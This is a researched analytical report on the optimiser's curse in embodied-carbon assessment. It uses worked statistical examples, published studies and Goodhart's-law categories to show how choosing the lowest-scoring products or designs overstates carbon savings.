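Now take a design that scores 50 kg below the average. Some of that is probably a real advantage and some is probably favourable error. To predict the real part from the score, multiply the 50 kg by the covariance of true value and score, divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is τ², because the error is unrelated to the true value, so the multiplier is τ² / (τ² + σ²), which is ρ. If true values and errors are both normal, this gives the exact average:

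E[T given S] = μ + ρ(S − μ)

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, applies this formula to managers judging new projects from imperfect estimates, and explains it as regression to the mean. A project can look unusually good because it is good or because the error was favourable, so a manager who sees a high estimate should think both more likely than before.

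The formula also applies to the winner. Its apparent saving is μ − S, which is how far its score falls below the average option's. On average, a fraction ρ of this saving is real and the remaining 1 − ρ is error.

For example, suppose designs for a building average 500 kg per square metre, with τ = 40 and σ = 30. Then ρ = 1600/2500 = 0.64, and the scores have a standard deviation of 50. The best of ten designs will score about 1.54 × 50 = 77 kg below average, at 423. Of that saving, 49 kg is real and 28 kg is error, so the design's true value is about 451.

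With 1,000 designs the apparent saving rises to 162 kg and the real saving to 104 kg, and error still makes up 36% of the apparent saving. So a larger search finds better designs, but it also widens the gap in kilograms between the winner's apparent and real savings. Thaler gives the example of a university department that interviews more candidates for a job. It will probably hire someone better, but that person is also more likely to fall short of the department's expectations.

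Changing the quality of the data has a less intuitive effect. Keep ten designs and τ = 40, and vary only the size of the errors:

| σ (kg) | ρ | Apparent saving (kg) | Real saving (kg) | Error (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 69 | 55 | 14 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 77 | 49 | 28 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 111 | 34 | 77 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 138 | 28 | 110 |

As the data get worse, the real saving falls by more than half, while the apparent saving more than doubles. A team with poor data will report a larger saving than a team with perfect data, even if both are honest.

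In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator ranking 30 programmes by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true values had a standard deviation of 100 and the errors 50, so ρ = 0.8. Over ten thousand runs, the winner's estimate was typically about 25% above its true value. The formula also gives 25%, because an error share of 20% is a quarter of the real share of 80%.

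The constant share of error relies on the distributions being normal. For other symmetric distributions with a single peak, Rasmusen proves only that the expected true value lies between the score and the average. The share also refers to savings measured from the average option. A firm that measures its savings from an unusually carbon-heavy design will report a larger number, with a different share of error.

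### When some scores are less reliable than others

So far every score has had the same σ. In practice, an engineer may compare a concrete frame, scored from the supplier's own EPDs, with a frame in a new material that has only a rough generic figure.

Suppose concrete frames and new-material frames both average 500 kg and have the same real spread, τ = 40 kg, but the spread of the error, σ, is 30 kg for concrete and 80 kg for the new material. A concrete design that scores 440 kg has an apparent saving of 60 kg, of which 0.64 × 60 = 38 kg is probably real. A new-material design that scores 400 kg has an apparent saving of 100 kg, of which only 0.2 × 100 = 20 kg is probably real. The new-material design therefore has higher expected emissions, 480 kg compared with 462 kg, even though its score is lower.

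An optimiser tends to pick options with large errors, because large errors produce more extreme scores in both directions and the optimiser takes its winner from one extreme. In a second simulation, titotal gave half of the 30 programmes errors with a standard deviation of 200 instead of 50, and left the true values unchanged. The top-scoring programme came from the less certain group 93% of the time. In most of those runs, the best-scoring programme in the other group was actually better. On average, ignoring the less certain group would have saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest score overall.

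When all the scores are equally reliable, the option with the lowest carbon score is overrated but still the best choice. When some scores are less reliable than others, that option can be a predictably bad choice.

### Does the error matter if the choice is right?

When all the scores are equally reliable, E[T given S] rises steadily with S, so the design with the lowest score also has the lowest expected emissions. Correcting every score in the same way would not change the ranking. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision.

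I think this is right for a client who has five similar frames, must build one of them, and will never use the number for anything else. That client may still choose wrongly and suffer a loss, but only better information about the designs will help with that, not rescaling the scores.

Most clients do use the number to compare the winner with something outside the search, such as a carbon limit, a price, or a design they already know well. Suppose the team in the earlier example has a standard design with emissions of 450 kg, a figure it knows much more precisely. The best of the ten new designs scores 423 kg, which looks like an improvement of 27 kg. But its expected true value is 451 kg, so the team would do slightly better with the standard design. The bias led to the wrong decision even though the ranking of the ten new designs was fine.

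Rasmusen works out how much better a new option must look before it is worth adopting. In the notation for carbon, with K for the known design's emissions, the new design's score should be below

K − (σ²/τ²)(μ − K)

which here is 450 − (900/1600) × 50, or about 422. The margin grows with the error variance and shrinks as the real differences between new designs get larger. In one of Rasmusen's own examples, where higher values are better, the existing policy is worth 100, new policies average 90, and the errors are as large as the real differences. A new policy then has to look as if it is worth 110. Rasmusen adds that the extra margin depends on knowing the existing option's value. If the team knew the standard design only through another score of the same kind, with the same average and reliability, it could simply pick the lower of the two.

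The number also matters when somebody adds up the results of many choices. Gelman's example is a decision tree in which one of several situations arises and the decision maker then picks the better-looking of two options. Each pick may be sensible, but averaging the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. If a developer built a hundred projects, each the best-scoring of ten designs under the assumptions above, random errors would largely cancel across the projects, but the company's reported total would still understate the carbon by an average of 28 kg per square metre.

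Clients may also use the size of a claimed saving to decide whom to hire. If two consultants search equally good sets of designs, and the first's estimates have errors of 20 kg and the second's have errors of 80 kg, their apparent savings will average 69 kg and 138 kg. A client who therefore hires the second consultant gets half the real saving the first would have delivered.

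## How much of a claimed carbon saving could be error?

Suppose a contractor has to choose between fifty insulation boards that do the same job. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true values for a real list like this. For the amount the building needs, the boards' true emissions average 300 kg CO2e, with a standard deviation of 30 kg. The errors in their scores are independent, average zero and also have a standard deviation of 30 kg. The true emissions and the errors are both normally distributed.

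The scores then have a standard deviation of √(30² + 30²) = 42.4 kg. The lowest of fifty scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, at 300 − 2.25 × 42.4 = 205 kg. Real differences and errors vary equally here, so the reliability ratio is 0.5 and only half of the winner's 95 kg advantage over the mean is real. The winning board's true value averages 252 kg. The contractor would report a saving of 32% and achieve 16%.

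The choice is still worth making, since it cuts emissions by 48 kg. Individual searches will differ from these averages, but the winner's score is too low in about 98% of them.

Halving the error to 15 kg raises the reliability ratio to 0.8:

| | Error of 30 kg | Error of 15 kg | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score (kg) | 205 | 225 | 233 |
| Its true value (kg) | 252 | 240 | 233 |
| Apparent saving | 32% | 25% | 22% |
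| Real saving | 16% | 20% | 22% |

The contractor can't tell from the scores how much of the saving is real. A spread of 42 kg could come half from error, as in the example, entirely from real differences, or entirely from error. The lowest score would average 205 kg in all three cases, but the true value of that option would average 252, 205 or 300 kg respectively.

### Twenty choices in one building

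Suppose a building needs twenty kinds of product, and each kind has its own list of fifty products like the one above, with errors of 30 kg. If the building is made from average products, its embodied carbon is 20 × 300 = 6,000 kg.

If a designer picks the twenty products without looking at their scores, the errors partly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 30 × √20 = 134 kg, or 6.7 kg per category.

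If the designer picks the lowest score in every category, the errors add up, as in the earlier example with ten categories. At about 48 kg each, they total 954 kg on average, so a building that scores 4,092 kg actually causes about 5,046 kg. The claimed saving is still 32%, and the actual saving is still 16%.

An engineer might run a Monte Carlo simulation to find out how far to trust the 4,092 kg. The simulation replaces each carbon factor with a random value from a range around the declared one, adds up the building's emissions, and repeats this thousands of times. In this example, 95% of the totals would fall between 3,829 and 4,355 kg, but the expected true value is almost 700 kg above the top of that range.

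The simulation uses the right size of error but centres it on the wrong value. It draws values evenly on both sides of each winning score, as if the score were equally likely to be too high or too low. That is reasonable for a product that nobody chose for its score, but the lowest of fifty scores is more likely to be too low, so its values should centre on about 252 kg, not 205 kg.

The problem gets worse as the number of categories, n, grows, because selection bias grows in proportion to n, but ordinary error only to √n. The expected true total is about 1.6√n standard deviations above the score. This expected total is inside the 95% range for one product, just outside it for two, and 7.1 standard deviations from the score for twenty. The 95% range also shrinks, from ±29% of the score for one product to ±6% for twenty, so the wrong answer looks more precise.

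Better data help, but not enough, because even with errors of 15 kg the building's score is about 300 kg too low on average, or 4.5 standard deviations of the ordinary error.

In real buildings, a few materials such as concrete and steel usually account for most of the embodied carbon, so ordinary errors cancel less than they do across twenty equal categories. Products in one category may also share some of their error, which reduces the selection bias.

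### Savings calculated from product databases

Claimed carbon savings of about a third are common in building-industry publicity. One Click LCA, a Finnish company that sells life-cycle assessment software, published one such figure alongside its annual survey of construction professionals. Zacharia (2025) writes in *One Click LCA study shows EPDs shape AEC purchasing decisions* that choosing the lowest-carbon product for every material in a building can cut emissions by more than one-third.

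The trade press reported this figure as a survey result, for example in REMI Network's *Lack of regulations and data hinder LCA progress* (2025). But Zacharia credits the company's own research, separately from the survey. Mela (2024) explains in *The top 2024 sustainability data insights from the built environment* that the company calculated the figure from its database of more than 250,000 products. The survey answers were mostly lower, with 31% of the architects, engineers and builders reporting reductions of up to 20% and 23% reporting up to 30%.

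The size of a claimed saving also depends on the baseline. When One Click LCA (2024) launched a search tool for the database, it compared the lowest-carbon materials available with the highest-carbon ones. Few projects would otherwise have used the highest-carbon product for every material. If the highest score is 120, the average 100 and the lowest 80, the lowest is a third below the highest but only 20% below the average.

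Comparing the lowest-scoring product with the highest introduces selection error at both ends, because the highest score is probably too high. If half the variation in scores is error, the true values in this example would be about 110 and 90. The real saving would be 18% compared with the highest-scoring product, or 10% compared with the average one. If only a fifth of the variation is error (a reliability ratio of 0.8), the savings would be 28% and 16%.

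None of these announcements mentions or allows for error in the declared figures. One Click LCA does report that its experts review the quality of all the data. A review can catch a wrong unit, but two EPDs based on different assumptions about electricity can both pass.

The claim could still be roughly right. Mela notes that the potential is particularly large for concrete and steel, where slag and scrap do lower emissions. But nobody can work out how much of the claimed one-third saving is real without an estimate of how much of the spread in the database is error.

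One Click LCA's *2026 Carbon Experts Report* (2026) makes a newer, larger claim that a reduction of up to 40% is possible where reliable product data are available. Only 12% of the professionals surveyed gave a figure above 30%. The report's headline result is that 88% believe embodied carbon can be reduced "up to 30%", but this includes the 34% who answered between zero and 10%.

### Savings from carbon targets

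In *Quantification of uncertainty in product stage embodied carbon calculations for buildings*, Marsh, Orr and Ibell (2021) treated data error more carefully. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation on the highest-impact materials in a British educational building with a production-stage score of 525 kg per square metre. They based each material's range on the spread of carbon factors in a database where they could, and interpolated where they couldn't.

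The results averaged 526 kg, with a standard deviation of 10.0%, and ranged from 50% to 140% of the original score. For the foundations and structure alone, they averaged 312 kg, with a standard deviation of 11.9%.

Centring the simulation on the score makes sense here because the procedure is meant for early design, when the assessor has to use average data and nobody has yet chosen products for their low figures. It would no longer make sense for a later version of the building in which the contractor had bought the lowest-scoring product in each category.

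Marsh and colleagues also proposed setting a target for each material based on the spread of its carbon factors. They calculated that meeting the targets would cut production-stage emissions by at least 29% for the full building and 33% for the structure. These figures exclude "EPD uncertainty", the error in the EPDs that a contractor would use to show that products meet the targets.

Buying to a target also selects for favourable error. In the fifty-board example, suppose the target is 258 kg, one standard deviation of the scores below the average. Every board that meets it has a declared saving of at least 14%, but a board that scores exactly 258 kg has an expected true value of 279 kg, a saving of 7%.

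The numbers chosen for the illustrative example give an apparent saving of 32%, which is close to these published figures by coincidence. The similarity isn't evidence that half of any published saving is error.

### What optimisation studies check

Researchers who optimise buildings by computer often consider a different kind of uncertainty. *Classifying design-related uncertainties in LCA-based building optimization* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 papers containing 63 automated searches, looking at uncertainty about decisions the design team had not yet made, such as the type of roof or heating system.

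They found that studies tend to give these undecided items a default value or leave them out of the calculation. Only 5% of the searches optimised the building's structure, compared with 92% for the exterior walls, and many left the structure out of the assessment.

Such gaps can change which design ranks best. Bi and colleagues cite a study in which the best designs under different heating and ventilation systems differed in environmental performance by more than 15%. But a default value applies to every candidate, so much of its error cancels when a computer ranks them. An error in the carbon factor for one manufacturer's product affects only the designs that use that product, so it does not cancel in the same way. None of the sixteen types of uncertainty in the review covers this kind of error.

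A University of Hertfordshire study, *Modular multi-domain AI framework for sustainable construction material optimisation* (Pournaghshband, Piadeh and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the fifty-board example. The researchers searched for the best materials for a five-storey concrete office, keeping the quantities fixed and choosing among 8 datasets for concrete, 19 for reinforcing steel and 8 for cement, all from One Click LCA's software. Differences in production-stage carbon between their designs therefore come entirely from the choice of dataset.

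The researchers trained neural networks on about 1,500 combinations to predict what the software would calculate. A search algorithm then used the predictions to find mixes with the best combined index of carbon, circularity, cost and five other measures. Finally, the researchers rebuilt the winning mixes in the software to check the predictions.

This check can detect only one of two errors. Write d for the error a network makes in predicting the software's score. The network's prediction is then

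P = S + d = T + e + d

Comparing P with S reveals d, but the data error e is in both and cancels.

The results for d show no sign that the search exploited the networks' mistakes. The typical difference for embodied carbon was 2.46% for the winning mixes and 2.42% for forty test mixes that the researchers had not selected for their scores, and the differences centred close to zero. Pournaghshband and colleagues describe the check as an independent validation of their workflow, but they acknowledge that they did not independently verify the datasets.

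The data error could still matter. The nineteen steels range from mostly virgin steel to steel with a high recycled content, and the real difference in emissions between those is large. The search would therefore be fairly reliable in choosing recycled over virgin steel, but not in choosing between two recycled steels with similar figures. If all nineteen had equal emissions, the lowest figure would on average be 1.8 standard deviations of the error too low.

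The truss-bridge search described earlier, from *A differentiable structural analysis framework for high-performance design optimization*, uses much less carbon data, with one fixed carbon factor for steel and one for glued laminated timber. Its 64 combinations therefore contain only two independent errors in the factors. If the two materials were truly equal for every part of the bridge, the winner's expected gap would be 0.56 standard deviations, as for two options, rather than the 2.3 expected for 64 independent ones.

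An error in the carbon factor for either timber or steel affects all six groups of members. If the timber factor is too low, timber looks better than it should in every group. Varying that factor while holding the steel factor fixed would show how large the error must be before a different combination scores best.

### Why changing every factor together is a weak test

*Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (Jadhav, Nagaraju and Liu, 2026) makes a stronger claim of robustness. It compares 611 ways of dividing the 25 cooling units of the Frontier supercomputer in the United States among two to six water circuits. The best layout had two circuits, serving 14 and 11 units. Over seven years it would cause 3,320.7 tonnes of CO2e, 50.2 tonnes (1.5%) less than the four-circuit layout that the operators built.

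The researchers then tested the result in 15 scenarios, including a 30% rise and a 30% fall in the embodied-carbon factors. The two-circuit layout remained among the best designs every time, so they concluded that the result didn't depend on contested assumptions.

The arithmetic guarantees this result for carbon. Let E be a layout's embodied carbon and O its operational carbon. If every embodied-carbon factor changes by a fraction k, the difference between layouts A and B becomes

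(1 + k)(E_A − E_B) + (O_A − O_B)

The winning layout has both the lowest embodied carbon and the lowest operational carbon of the 611 layouts. Multiplying every layout's embodied carbon by the same factor, whether 0.7, 1.3 or even 10, therefore cannot give another layout a lower total.

The other scenarios are no harder to pass. A longer operating life or dirtier electricity only rescales operational carbon. Material prices and the discount rate don't enter the carbon calculation, and five of the 15 scenarios repeat the central case.

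The choice among the fifty insulation boards would pass the same test, although half of the chosen board's apparent saving is error. If an engineer multiplies all fifty scores by 0.7 or 1.3, the same board still has the lowest score. To check whether the choice depends on error in the scores, the engineer would have to vary each board's error separately.

For the cooling layouts, errors matter if they affect some layouts more than others. Jadhav and colleagues assume that the pumps, heat exchangers and other equipment account for 1,134 tonnes of embodied carbon in every layout, because a few large machines have the same total capacity as several small ones. The layouts' embodied carbon therefore differs only because of their pipes.

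The best three-circuit layout has an estimated carbon total just 15 tonnes higher than that of the winning two-circuit layout. If the larger machines in the two-circuit layout embodied 1.4% more carbon than the researchers assume, and the three-circuit figure was correct, the three-circuit layout would have the lower total.

The optimiser's curse is probably small in this study, despite the 611 options, because every layout uses the same factors for pipes and equipment. The greater risk is that an assumption built into all the scores favours one kind of layout.

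### No direct measurement yet

No published study appears to have measured the optimiser's curse in embodied carbon, though researchers have recognised the underlying uncertainty. *Towards net zero carbon buildings*, a University of Bath research project, warns that designers usually work with single-point estimates and that it is unclear how confident they can be that one option is really lower-carbon than another.

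*On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* (2023), a paper on carbon accounting, has the title closest to this report's subject. It argues that embodied-carbon estimates are less accurate than operational ones because inaccuracies compound along the supply chain. But one of its main concerns is double-counting, since one company's operational emissions are also part of its customers' embodied emissions. Double-counting can overstate total emissions across an economy even if nobody uses the estimates to choose between options.

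*CarbonClarity* (2025) gives computer hardware designers a probability distribution for embodied carbon instead of a single number, and finds that building a processor from several smaller chips can reduce the uncertainty. A distribution is more informative, but for a winning design it needs to account for the fact that the design was selected for its low estimate. Otherwise it has the same problem as the Monte Carlo range for the twenty-category building.

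Researchers could measure the effect directly by comparing products that buyers had chosen for their low declared figures with a random sample from the same lists. They would re-estimate the emissions of both groups using fresh data from the factories and their suppliers. If the new figures were higher than the declared ones by an average of 40 kg for the chosen products and 5 kg for the random sample, about 35 kg of the chosen products' apparent advantage would be selection error. The comparison would miss any error that the new estimates shared with the old ones, such as the same wrong figure for a supplier's electricity.

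## What if the errors are large, lopsided or deliberate?

The errors in the fifty-board example were normally distributed and unrelated to how good each board was, so a longer list was always worth searching. This no longer holds if some records are badly wrong, if the errors depend on the product, or if somebody deliberately made a number lower than it should be.

### Mistakes that win

Suppose 1% of the boards' records contain a mistake that makes the score ten times too low. The 1% is illustrative, because nobody has published a rate for real databases. The chance that a list of n boards includes at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 boards and 99% for 500.

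An average board with this slip scores 30 kg, while the lowest correct record on a list of fifty scores about 205 kg, so the slipped board wins. The slip fell on it by chance, so its true emissions are still about 300 kg and the contractor saves nothing by choosing it. With everything else as before, the average results are:

| Boards on the list | Chance of at least one slip | Real saving without slips (kg) | Real saving with slips (kg) |
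|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 33 | 30 |
| 50 | 39% | 48 | 30 |
| 200 | 87% | 58 | 18 |
| 500 | 99% | 64 | 23 |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 78 | 48 |

Searching 200 boards gives a worse result than searching ten. The saving recovers on very long lists only because they contain many boards with slips, and the search picks the best of these. With 5,000 boards, about fifty have slips, and the contractor does only as well as someone who searched fifty clean records.

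In a building with twenty such categories of fifty products each, slips would decide about eight of the twenty choices. The designer would claim a saving of about 55% but achieve 10%.

Errors that overstate carbon do little harm. A board listed at 3,000 kg instead of 300 never gets chosen, so the buyer loses one candidate.

Anyone would query an insulation board with a tenth of its competitors' emissions. Software companies also screen for such records. One Click LCA's help pages describe automated checks that flag an EPD if a mandatory indicator is blank or exactly zero, and its *Ineligible Data & EPDs* describes a ten-point verification that data must pass. Users can still choose an EPD with a minor error if they confirm the choice. But a board that scores half its correct value, at about 150 kg, would usually come first on a list of fifty, and a reviewer would have much less reason to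 doubt it.

### When a huge error is likelier than a huge saving

Slips are an extreme case of heavy-tailed errors, whose very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Their effect is easier to see when a higher score is better, so let S be a design's apparent saving compared with the average, T its real saving and e the amount by which S overstates T.

Suppose designs for a building average 500 kg per square metre, and their real savings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 kg. The errors might also be normal with a standard deviation of 40 kg, or they might follow Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, on the same 40 kg scale. Typical errors are similar in size under both, with half smaller than 27 kg under the first and 33 kg under the second. Extreme errors differ much more: fewer than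 1% of normal errors above 160 kg are also above 200 kg, compared with 66% of the heavy-tailed ones.

If a client considers only designs with at least a certain apparent saving, their real saving averages:

| Apparent saving of at least (kg) | Real saving, normal errors (kg) | Real saving, heavy-tailed errors (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 | 28 |
| 80 | 53 | 31 |
| 120 | 70 | 27 |
| 200 | 107 | 17 |
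| 400 | 204 | 8 |

If the errors are normally distributed, an enormous apparent saving is most likely a large real saving plus a large error, because a saving or an error big enough to produce it alone would be extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, the most likely explanation is an ordinary design with one enormous error. Ranking designs by apparent saving then gives the wrong order, and a client would do better with a design that appears to save 80 kg than with one that appears to save 400 kg.

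Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas proved in 2023 when this happens, in a blog post with a technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The formal version is in a later paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*. As the threshold for S rises without limit, the average T of the selected options falls back to the average of all options if:

- T and e are independent, and T has a finite mean.
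- e is subexponential. This means that for two independent errors, P(e₁ + e₂ > x) / P(e > x) approaches 2 as x grows. A huge total is twice as likely as a single huge error because either error can be the huge one, and it almost never comes from two fairly large errors.
- T has a lighter tail than e by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, xᵖ × P(T > x) / P(e > x) approaches 0.

They also proved a converse. If T and e are independent, T has no upper limit, and the probability of large errors falls so fast that P(e > x + 1) / P(e > x) approaches 0 as x grows, then the average T of the selected options grows without limit. Normal errors meet this condition.

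If the errors are independent of T, selecting on S may be useless, but on average it does no worse than picking at random. For any given error e, requiring S to be above a threshold means requiring T to be above some value, which cannot lower the average of T.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rough rule for how selective a buyer can be when errors have power-law tails. It can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.9 (a reliability ratio of 0.81), the smallest fraction the rule supports is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the best of fifty, or the top 2%, would need a correlation of 0.9998. The rule is based on whether scores still track true values among the selected options,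 which is a stricter test than whether those options beat the average.

These results describe what happens in the limit, but a carbon score can't normally fall below zero, so no favourable error can be larger than the product's own emissions. No one has established whether errors in carbon data have heavy tails, and studies tend to assume that they don't. For example, *Engineering Carbon Credits Towards A Responsible FinTech Era* (2025) describes an embodied-carbon simulation that assumed carbon factors were normally distributed. The practical warning is in the middle of the table, where the real saving starts to shrink long before the limit. A database with mostly small errors and a few slips behaves the same way over that range.

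### When the worst products have the most favourable errors

The zero limit also means that errors in carbon scores can't be fully independent of true values, because a high-emission product has more emissions to leave out. When manufacturers fill gaps in their data, those with below-average emissions gain by measuring their own, while those with above-average emissions gain by using the industry average where the rules allow it. If both groups do so, the favourable errors go to the products with the highest emissions.

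Picking the options with the best scores can do worse than choosing at random when the errors depend on the true values. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) modelled a case where true values are positive and average 1, higher is better, and the worst options tend to have the largest favourable errors. In one version, options scoring above a high threshold m have an average true value of about 1/m². With a threshold of 10, that is about 0.01, a hundredth of the average from random choice.

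In their other, milder case, T and e are both normal but correlated. If real differences are larger than errors, the selected options keep getting better as the threshold rises, and the correlation changes only how quickly they improve.

Even light-tailed errors that average zero for every kind of option can stop a search from improving. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which exceptional options, good or bad, have exact scores, while ordinary options, those within one standard deviation of the average, have normal errors. Ordinary products fill the top of the list despite the exact data on the best ones, because only ordinary products' scores can be inflated by error. The average true value of the winners therefore levels off. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as zero, the same as random choice, but the limit is one standard deviation above average, because the better ordinary options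 need less error to reach the top.

This could easily happen with EPDs. A manufacturer that has invested in a low-carbon plant may also pay for careful, specific data, and then lose the sale to a competitor with a vague and flattering figure.

### An accurate model with a false best option

Many scores come from a statistical model instead of a record. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows why the usual reassurance, that the model was accurate in tests on data it had not seen, isn't enough.

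In their simplest example, a decision maker chooses a setting t between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak at t₀, then drops in a straight line to zero at t = 1. There is no noise and an unlimited amount of data, spread evenly over all settings. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. By least squares, its slope is

(1 + t₀)/2 × the peak benefit

Let the peak benefit be 100 and t₀ be 0.99. The fitted line has a slope of 99.5 and matches the truth closely everywhere except in the last 1% of the range. It explains 96% of the variation in benefits. But because the line slopes upwards, the optimiser picks t = 1, where the model predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the decision maker gets zero.

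More data wouldn't help, since the supply is already unlimited. Using one model to choose and another, fitted on separate data, to check wouldn't help either, because both would produce the same line. The error is systematic because a straight line can't bend, and the region where it fails is too small to affect the average accuracy.

A more flexible model could follow the bend, but analysts have to regularise flexible models to stop them fitting noise. Regularisation pulls a model's estimates towards zero unless the data clearly support them. Bastani and colleagues' second example has two cities, A and B, and refugees whose job prospects depend on a personal characteristic x but not on the city. Almost all the historical records come from B, so they show that x matters there but not whether it also matters in A. Regularisation leads the model to treat half of x's effect as common to both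 cities and half as specific to B. The model therefore predicts outcomes in B correctly but gives x half its true effect in A.

People with a low x therefore appear to do better in A, where the model halves their disadvantage. The optimiser sends them there and reports an average gain of about 0.2 times the true effect of x, but the actual gain is zero. New samples show the same false gain because they all have the same shortage of records from A.

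To see how large this effect could be, the researchers built a simulation resembling a real refugee-matching programme, with 43 locations and 33,000 past cases. They generated the employment outcomes so that no assignment could do better than chance. One published matching method still appeared to produce a gain of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range claimed in the literature. The simulation doesn't show that real refugee matching fails. After the researchers shared their criticism, one of the original teams sought to establish that its gains were real by producing new estimates from observed outcomes alone, without modelling how refugees would have fared elsewhere.

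The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from the past decade in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the researchers judged the improvement with a model, and in 35 they used the same model they had used to choose the decision. The most common justification was that the model was accurate.

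### Carbon factors predicted by machine

Carbon assessors have a strong incentive to use such models, because so many records are missing. A third of the products in a sample taken for the British government had no UK-based EPD. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) reviews work that uses neural networks, random forests and other methods to fill gaps in life-cycle data. *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes models that predict a product's carbon footprint from a text code for its molecular structure, and warns that scarce data will limit their accuracy for novel materials. Those are the materials a search for low-carbon options is most likely to find.

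Suppose a model has learned the emissions of insulation boards almost entirely from one region, where a typical board causes 300 kg of emissions. Boards from a second region, which supplied 1% of the training records, cause 100 kg more in manufacture because their factories run on coal power, but 70 kg less in transport because they are closer to the site, so their true total is 330 kg. If regularisation halves the poorly documented effect of coal power and changes nothing else, the model predicts 280 kg. The contractor switches to the second region and reports a saving of 20 kg per board, when emissions have actually risen by 30 kg.

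Testing the model on typical records would barely reveal the problem. If an otherwise perfect model is wrong by 50 kg on 1% of boards, its typical (root-mean-square) error is only about 5 kg.

The same applies to models that predict quantities. One study covered in *Engineering Carbon Credits* trained models on 70 construction projects in China's Yangtze River Delta to predict how much material a building needs. The models may work well for another ordinary building in the region, but an optimiser that tries thousands of unusual designs will mostly need predictions for buildings unlike any of the 70.

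The University of Hertfordshire team, whose networks predicted the output of assessment software, could guard against this by rebuilding the winning mixes in that software. This check isn't available for a new material with no EPD. *Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems* (Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, 2025) proposes standards for software that matches materials to carbon factors or generates whole product footprints. It sets no accuracy targets because few datasets with trusted answers exist. It also reports that requiring such software to quantify uncertainty would go beyond what even the best current methods without AI can do.

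The researchers work for Watershed, a company that sells carbon accounting software, and they recommend testing a system as a whole instead of reviewing it line by line. This makes sense for a company that wants a total for 10,000 purchased materials, because many of the errors will cancel and matching the materials by hand, at ten minutes each, would take an expert about a working year. But testing the whole system does little to protect a buyer who sorts the same 10,000 lines and picks the lowest, because a system with a good average score can still make large errors on the few lines the buyer picks. The researchers' criteria do include a flag for poor matches, which would help if buyers excluded flagged products or checked them by hand.

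### Choosing the rules and the tool

None of the errors discussed so far were meant to mislead. But where the rules leave room for choice, people who gain from a low score can choose the options that lower it without breaking a rule. In Konradsen and colleagues' window study, one programme's default lifetime alone cut the declared total by 43%.

Manufacturers distort the ranking when they use this freedom unevenly. Suppose one board causes 300 kg of emissions and its maker declares 300 kg. Another causes 330 kg, but its maker uses permitted assumptions that cut the declared figure by 15%, to about 280 kg. The buyer picks the second board because its declared figure is lower, and the honest manufacturer learns to use the same assumptions next time.

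Design teams can choose their software too. AECOM's *The practical, technical and economic impacts of measuring and reducing embodied carbon* (2025), a report by an engineering consultancy for the British housing ministry, found that carbon tools give inconsistent results. It warned that this may encourage gaming, since the industry will probably want whichever tool produces the lowest figure. Competition would then reward the software companies whose methods produce the lowest figures. AECOM recommended a common methodology and independent verification of the tools. For the Auckland warehouse, a team that switched from SimaPro to openLCA would cut its reported carbon by 23% without changing the building.

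AECOM only predicted this behaviour, but there is some testimony that it already happens. One Click LCA's *When the measure becomes the target* reports a 2026 talk by Alistair Thomas, who leads life-cycle assessment in Britain for the engineering firm Buro Happold. Thomas described long contract negotiations over whether a target should be 600 or 605 kg per square metre. He said that in the vast majority of cases the design never changed, and the number was adjusted to account for missed elements or updated data. Detailed assessments came out higher than lazy ones, which rewarded leaving things out. This is one practitioner's experience, retold by a software vendor, with no figure for how often it happens. It does fit the evidence that omitting materials nearly always makes a building's embodied carbon look lower than it is.

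Thomas also described refurbishments that lose to redevelopments because emissions are compared per square metre. For example, a refurbishment of 5,000 square metres could cause 2,000 tonnes of emissions, or 400 kg per square metre, while a new building of 15,000 square metres could cause 5,250 tonnes, or 350 kg per square metre. The new building would score better despite causing more than two and a half times the emissions. As a developer could point out, the extra floor space sometimes has value and might replace a building elsewhere, but comparing buildings per square metre assumes this without checking.

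Unlike random errors, deliberate ones can bias the result even when there is no long list of designs to choose from, because someone can make a single design's score flattering. They also change with how people use the score, so if the typical error was estimated before a carbon limit came into force, that estimate may be far too small afterwards.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The carbon cases fit them as follows:

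| Form | Why the score stops tracking the true value | Carbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise | The best of fifty boards; a tenfold slip |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the usual relationship no longer holds | A predicted carbon factor for an unfamiliar material |
| Causal | The decision maker acts on the score, or on something linked to it, and breaks the link | A larger building to lower the figure per square metre |
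| Adversarial | Other people with their own goals respond to the score | A manufacturer's choice of EPD programme |

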